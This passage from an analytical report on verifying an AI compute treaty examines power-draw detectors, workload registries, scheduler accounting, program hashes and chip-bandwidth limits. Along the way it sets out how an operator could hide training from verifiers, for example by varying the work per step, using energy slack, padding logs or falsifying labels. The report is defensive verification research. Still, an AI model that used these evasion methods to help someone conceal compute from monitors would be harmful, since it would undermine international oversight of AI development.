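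The experiments simulated eight kinds of disguise, and only large variations in the amount of work per training step defeated the detector. The most effective version of this disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute observations. But a verifier can combine evidence over a whole training run. After a day, the detector had caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up at all, so watching for longer would not have helped.

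This disguise did not slow the GPUs down, but it made each calculation less useful. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small model this way, they needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. A government with spare chips might accept the extra computing.

All the power readings came from a simulation, and its inference part had not been checked against real measurements. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing large batches of prompts, could also set off the detector. Energy storage between the GPUs and the meter could smooth out the rhythm. The proposed countermeasure is a second meter on the storage, since the storage would have to charge and discharge at the same rhythm.

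These detectors address what kind of work ran, whereas the compute accounting described earlier also requires the amount. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing could fit within a plausible electricity bill:

most hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

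Suppose an honest operator could use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy on the declared work. An operator who uses only 80 can use the other 20 for hidden work. The range is wide in practice because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The hidden work also requires enough free time on the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs and found that a verifier who knew only total energy use could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is a worst case that real schedules may never reach, but the researchers found one schedule that hid 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could re-run the declared work under known conditions and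 other restrictions applied. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that would still equal the full capacity of 590 chips.

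## Which tracking practices would serve a treaty, and which would not

An energy limit as tight as 5.9% requires the verifier to re-run the declared work, and it can do that only if the operator has declared the work in detail. Supercomputing centers already keep some of the records such a declaration would need, but under a treaty the operator would control the software that collects them. A verifier could therefore rely on most of these practices only if someone other than the operator, or tamper-resistant hardware, collected the records.

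### What the treaty proposals ask for

Baker and colleagues propose that organizations declare which large AI clusters they own and what they use them for. The threshold would be thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which leaves out most university clusters. Each declaration of use would include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training code and data, users' prompts, and figures on how hard the chips worked. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar registry, detailed enough for someone else to repeat a training run.

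A treaty registry would contain far more than any center's tracker collects. For the script train.py in the earlier example, a center would know who ran it, for how long, and probably that it loaded PyTorch. The registry would contain the script itself, its settings and data, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

The verifier would use these copies to re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training, starting each from one saved copy and checking whether it arrived at the next. If the operator had falsified 5% of the stretches, and re-running a false one always exposed it, re-running 60 stretches would leave about a 5% chance (0.95^60) of missing every false one. In a run with 10,000 stretches, this check would take 0.6% of the original computing.

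Re-running is harder in practice, because two chips can get slightly different results from the same program if they add numbers in a different order and so round differently. For inference, Baker and colleagues suggest whole-number arithmetic, which mostly avoids the problem. More seriously, an operator might invent saved copies that pass the check without doing the training they describe. Baker and colleagues propose further tests to rule this out, but it is unclear which would be enough.

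The registry would also contain the operator's most valuable secrets. Both proposals therefore call for re-running the work in a facility that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator controls what information leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart expect such a facility could take years to set up, partly because each side would have to rule out hidden flaws in the chips.

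Inspectors could also read code at the operator's site. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might live there, with little contact with their home country, until the secrets they have seen are out of date. They would not need to see sensitive prompts, since a model should use the chips in much the same way whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. They would find it harder to confirm that the code they read is the code the chips run.

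When Scher and Thiergart discuss how to classify workloads from power use and similar measurements, they cite supercomputing research, namely Copos and Peisert's experiment with a current sensor and two other studies of power signatures. The operators in all three studies were honest. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements alone would expose a state determined to hide its training, since it might only have to slow the training by 20% to make it look like inference. But based on the studies, they are optimistic that each kind of work has a fairly stable signature, which inspectors could record while they have access to the code.

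Copos and Peisert's experiment is weak support for this because it repeated the same benchmarks with the same input. Kimpson's recordings are better evidence. Across five runs of text generation on four days, the signature check flagged only 5 of 850 windows. However, three of those runs were also used to build the detector or set its threshold, and all five used the same small model.

### Reporting laws in 2026

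Existing rules on training compute are much narrower than these proposals. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Kimpson and colleagues note. That requirement lasted from 2023 to 2025.

The European Union's AI Act is still in force. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million. As published in 2024, the act presumed that a general-purpose model posed systemic risk, and was therefore subject to stricter rules, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Parliament's guide to the law's timetable, *AI Act*, reports that legislators amended the act in 2026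 and that it will take full effect in 2028. The amendments may have affected the 10^25 figure, so the calculation below uses it only to indicate scale.

Under rules that apply to models, a developer can report every model it admits to training and still leave large blocks of chip time unexplained. A workload declaration would have to account for that time too, because an undeclared model would appear only as unexplained chip time.

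### Scheduler accounting

A complete scheduler log would record how many chip-hours each job took, when it ran and on which chips, but not what it computed. Inspectors would have better ways than the log to establish total chip-hours. They could count the chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to protect them. The log would still be useful for linking each declared job to the readings from particular chips.

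If the operator deleted a job from the log, the meters would show chips drawing power while the log had them idle. Padding would be harder to notice. An operator could record a real job as longer than it was and use the extra time for something else. One of the methods Baker and colleagues propose would limit this by estimating how long the declared work should have taken:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

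Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. At 40% utilization, a declared run of 10^24 operations on chips that can perform 10^15 operations per second would need about 694,000 chip-hours, so a log showing 900,000 would leave 206,000 unexplained. But if the operator secretly achieved 50%, the run took only about 556,000 chip-hours, and the declaration could hide another 139,000 chip-hours of undeclared work. The verifier could prevent this by assuming a higher utilization, but would then raise false alarms about honest operators whose code is slow.

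The log would reveal the size and timing of an operator's projects, which would interest a competitor. But it need not reveal any model or code, so it is probably the easiest of these records to share.

### Program hashes

A matching hash would prove that a file is identical to one the verifier has inspected. Scher and Thiergart would go further and use an allow list. An international authority would approve specific code, such as inference with a particular model on a particular type of server, and the chips would run only that code.

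A hash of the Python interpreter would reveal too little to serve a treaty. Baker and colleagues propose certificates that cover the code, the data and the model behind each result. The chip would sign each certificate with a digital key that the operator could not read. It would also keep a secure count of the certificates it issued, so that the operator could not delete one without leaving a gap.

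The chip itself or a secure processor attached to it has to collect the usage data, since the operator's own software could report an approved hash for every job. Even secure hardware may not be good enough. Baker and colleagues point out that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Fixing a flaw in the design of AI chips could require replacing millions of them.

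A hash by itself reveals very little, although anyone with a copy of a public program could recognize its hash. The operator would reveal more by letting the verifier inspect the code, and each new version would require another inspection.

### Lists of known software

File names are too easy to change, so a treaty's list would have to define each entry by something harder to fake, such as approved code or a recorded signature.

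The breadth of the entries would also matter. Even "inference" doesn't indicate the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart leave open how narrow an entry should be. For example, they don't know whether inference with one model would have the same signature on 128 chips as on 16. Narrow entries leave less room for hidden work, but inspectors would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of workload. An operator that wanted to cheat could openly argue for broad entries by citing the cost of inspections and the risk to its secrets, so the verifier should make the final decision about what goes on the list.

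The list would expose which models the operator runs and when it adopts a new one. If the operator got a false entry accepted, every job matching it would count as explained.

The centers' existing lists could be more directly useful for scientific work in AI data centers. GROMACS is public, so a verifier could get its own copy and re-run a declared simulation if the input was not secret. Baker and colleagues suggest open checks of this kind for non-sensitive work. They also suggest moving non-AI programs to chips that are not specialized for AI, which would be simpler for the verifier because training could be hidden among fewer kinds of legitimate work.

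### Performance records

Unlike a program name, a record of what the chips did can contradict a false declaration. An operator could replace readings taken by software, so a verifier would need its own instruments, such as power meters or network taps that copy the data passing between servers. At 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the verifier could keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues say that confirming from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

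An operator couldn't forge the readings of a well-secured meter, but could still disguise training, or save energy on the declared work to make room for hidden work. Re-running the declared work would help the verifier estimate how much energy it needed, but only if the verifier knew the chip's clock speed during the original run, since voltage changes with clock speed. Without that information, Kimpson and colleagues estimate, an energy meter could not rule out hidden work roughly equal to the machine's full declared capacity. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, although an antenna beside the rack might be able to detect it.

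Physical readings can also reveal more than the operator intends. Kimpson and colleagues cite studies in which researchers recovered the design of neural networks from a GPU's magnetic emissions and memory traffic. An operator would have a legitimate reason to insist on coarser readings, but these could make it harder to detect brief signs of training, such as the dip in current after each training step.

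### The unmatched category

The practice most worth copying is XDMoD's use of an "uncategorized" label. The label doesn't show what a job did, but keeping such a category prevents a verifier from mistaking a lack of information for compliance. Under a treaty, the category should include unmatched jobs, unrecorded jobs and any declared job that failed a check. Verifiers would calculate its size by subtracting the compute they could account for from the total.

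If the verifier measured the total, the operator could shrink that remainder only by getting false labels accepted. A small remainder would therefore be reassuring only if the verifier had good evidence for the labels.

The size of the remainder would reveal little about the operator's work, but investigating it could reveal a lot. Baker and colleagues propose asking for clarification first, then making more intrusive checks or temporarily pausing the cluster if doubts remain.

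A verifier could also limit the danger of unmatched jobs without identifying them. Scher and Thiergart would divide chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. A model can receive prompts and send replies over a very slow connection, but groups that train one model together normally have to exchange updates for all its weights. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group needs 85 kilobytes per second for inference and 131 gigabytes per second for training, about 1.5 million times as much.

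One proposal is to limit connections to 125 kilobytes per second, on the assumption that better methods could reduce training traffic by a factor of 10,000. Even with those methods, training would be about 100 times slower. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code. The main inconvenience is that loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would need short periods of faster connection, which the verifier would have to supervise.

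### How much training would fit in the unexplained time

Consider a data center with 10,000 GPUs that runs for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million GPU-hours. Assume that each GPU can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 at 16-bit precision, and that programs achieve 40% of this. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example for training. The total is:

21.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

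The table shows how much of this would fit in the time the verifier cannot explain, and how long the operator would need to reach 10^25 operations.

| Unexplained share of GPU-hours | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 × 10^24 | 19 months |
| 8.7% (unmatched and unrecorded on Blue Waters) | 2.7 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| 45% (unrecorded on XSEDE) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 64 days |
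| 61% (unmatched and unrecorded on XSEDE) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 47 days |

With 5% unexplained, the operator could do about a sixth of the training needed to reach the EU's 2024 threshold. An unexplained share of about 32% would be enough to reach it. With XSEDE's unrecorded share, the operator could exceed the threshold by 40%, but the XSEDE figures are only an illustration, since a treaty would presumably not allow an operator to leave whole machines out of the records.

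A fixed percentage would leave more computation unexplained as data centers grew. With 100,000 GPUs, 5% would be enough for 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. Baker and colleagues note that the most advanced AI development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. An operator could also combine the unexplained time of several sites. Seven data centers, each with 10,000 GPUs and 5% of their time unexplained, could together perform more than 10^25 operations in 90 days. A treaty should therefore limit the total unexplained operations across all of an operator's sites, instead of setting a percentage for each site.

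The result also depends on the threshold. At the 10^26 operations in the former US order, the single site with 5% unexplained would need almost 16 years, and the one with 45% would need 21 months. More efficient training methods would let an operator achieve as much with less computing, so either threshold could become too high.

Assuming 40% utilization may understate the hidden work, because an operator could optimize its secret training more carefully than its ordinary work, or use a number format in which the chips run faster. At 50% utilization, the 5% share would allow 1.9 × 10^24 operations.

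An energy meter could not confirm that the unexplained share was as low as 5%. At 40% utilization, 5% of GPU-hours is only 2% of the chips' peak capacity, while Kimpson and colleagues' tightest limit is 5.9% of peak capacity. At that limit, about 4.6 × 10^24 operations could stay hidden in this data center, three times as many as the 5% share. This comparison is rough, because they measured individual A100s and did not calculate a limit for a whole data center. But it suggests that the verifier would need evidence about particular jobs as well as an energy total.

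### Whether AI data centers would be easier to account for

A treaty would probably achieve better coverage than XSEDE did. Relatively few organizations operate thousands of high-end AI chips, so inspectors assigned to them might learn their work as well as the Blue Waters staff knew their users' projects.

AI workloads may also be more repetitive than those at supercomputing centers. Scher and Thiergart expect a large share of AI chips to run inference for a small number of popular models. If so, inspectors could account for much of the computing with a few approved signatures, just as ten programs used half of NERSC's computing time in 2018. An agreement could also require the operator to let inspectors read unfamiliar code and to stop any job it will not explain.

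Employees would be another source of evidence, and one that does not depend on any tracker. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, some of whom would know if a declaration was false. They suggest that the verifier meet privately with employees, who could compare the declaration with what they know. In the NSF mining case, too, the first evidence came from staff who noticed unusual behavior. However, a state could put more pressure on its employees to stay silent.

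AI companies change their code often, so the list of approved workloads would be hard to keep complete. There could also be more sites to monitor than it first appears. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for training across many locations may force a verifier to monitor data centers with only hundreds or low thousands of chips.

Training and inference may also become harder to separate even when the operator is honest. A developer can generate text with one model and then train another on it. The generation step is inference by any physical measurement, but it is part of building the new model. Scher and Thiergart point out that such steps could make up most of the computation in training, in which case restricting the connections between chips would not prevent most of the work. An agreement would have to specify whether generating training data counts toward the limit, and a verifier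 would need to know where the text went afterward.

The biggest difference under a treaty is that operators may have a motive to cheat. At an honest center, the unexplained computing time is spread over hundreds of small programs and accidental gaps, but a dishonest operator could put all of it into one forbidden training run. Fewer operators and more repetitive work would probably increase the share of computing that is labeled, though the operator would still choose which labels to falsify. A verifier could therefore have labels for 95% of computing time and still miss the forbidden run, which could be in the unlabeled 5% or under a false label.
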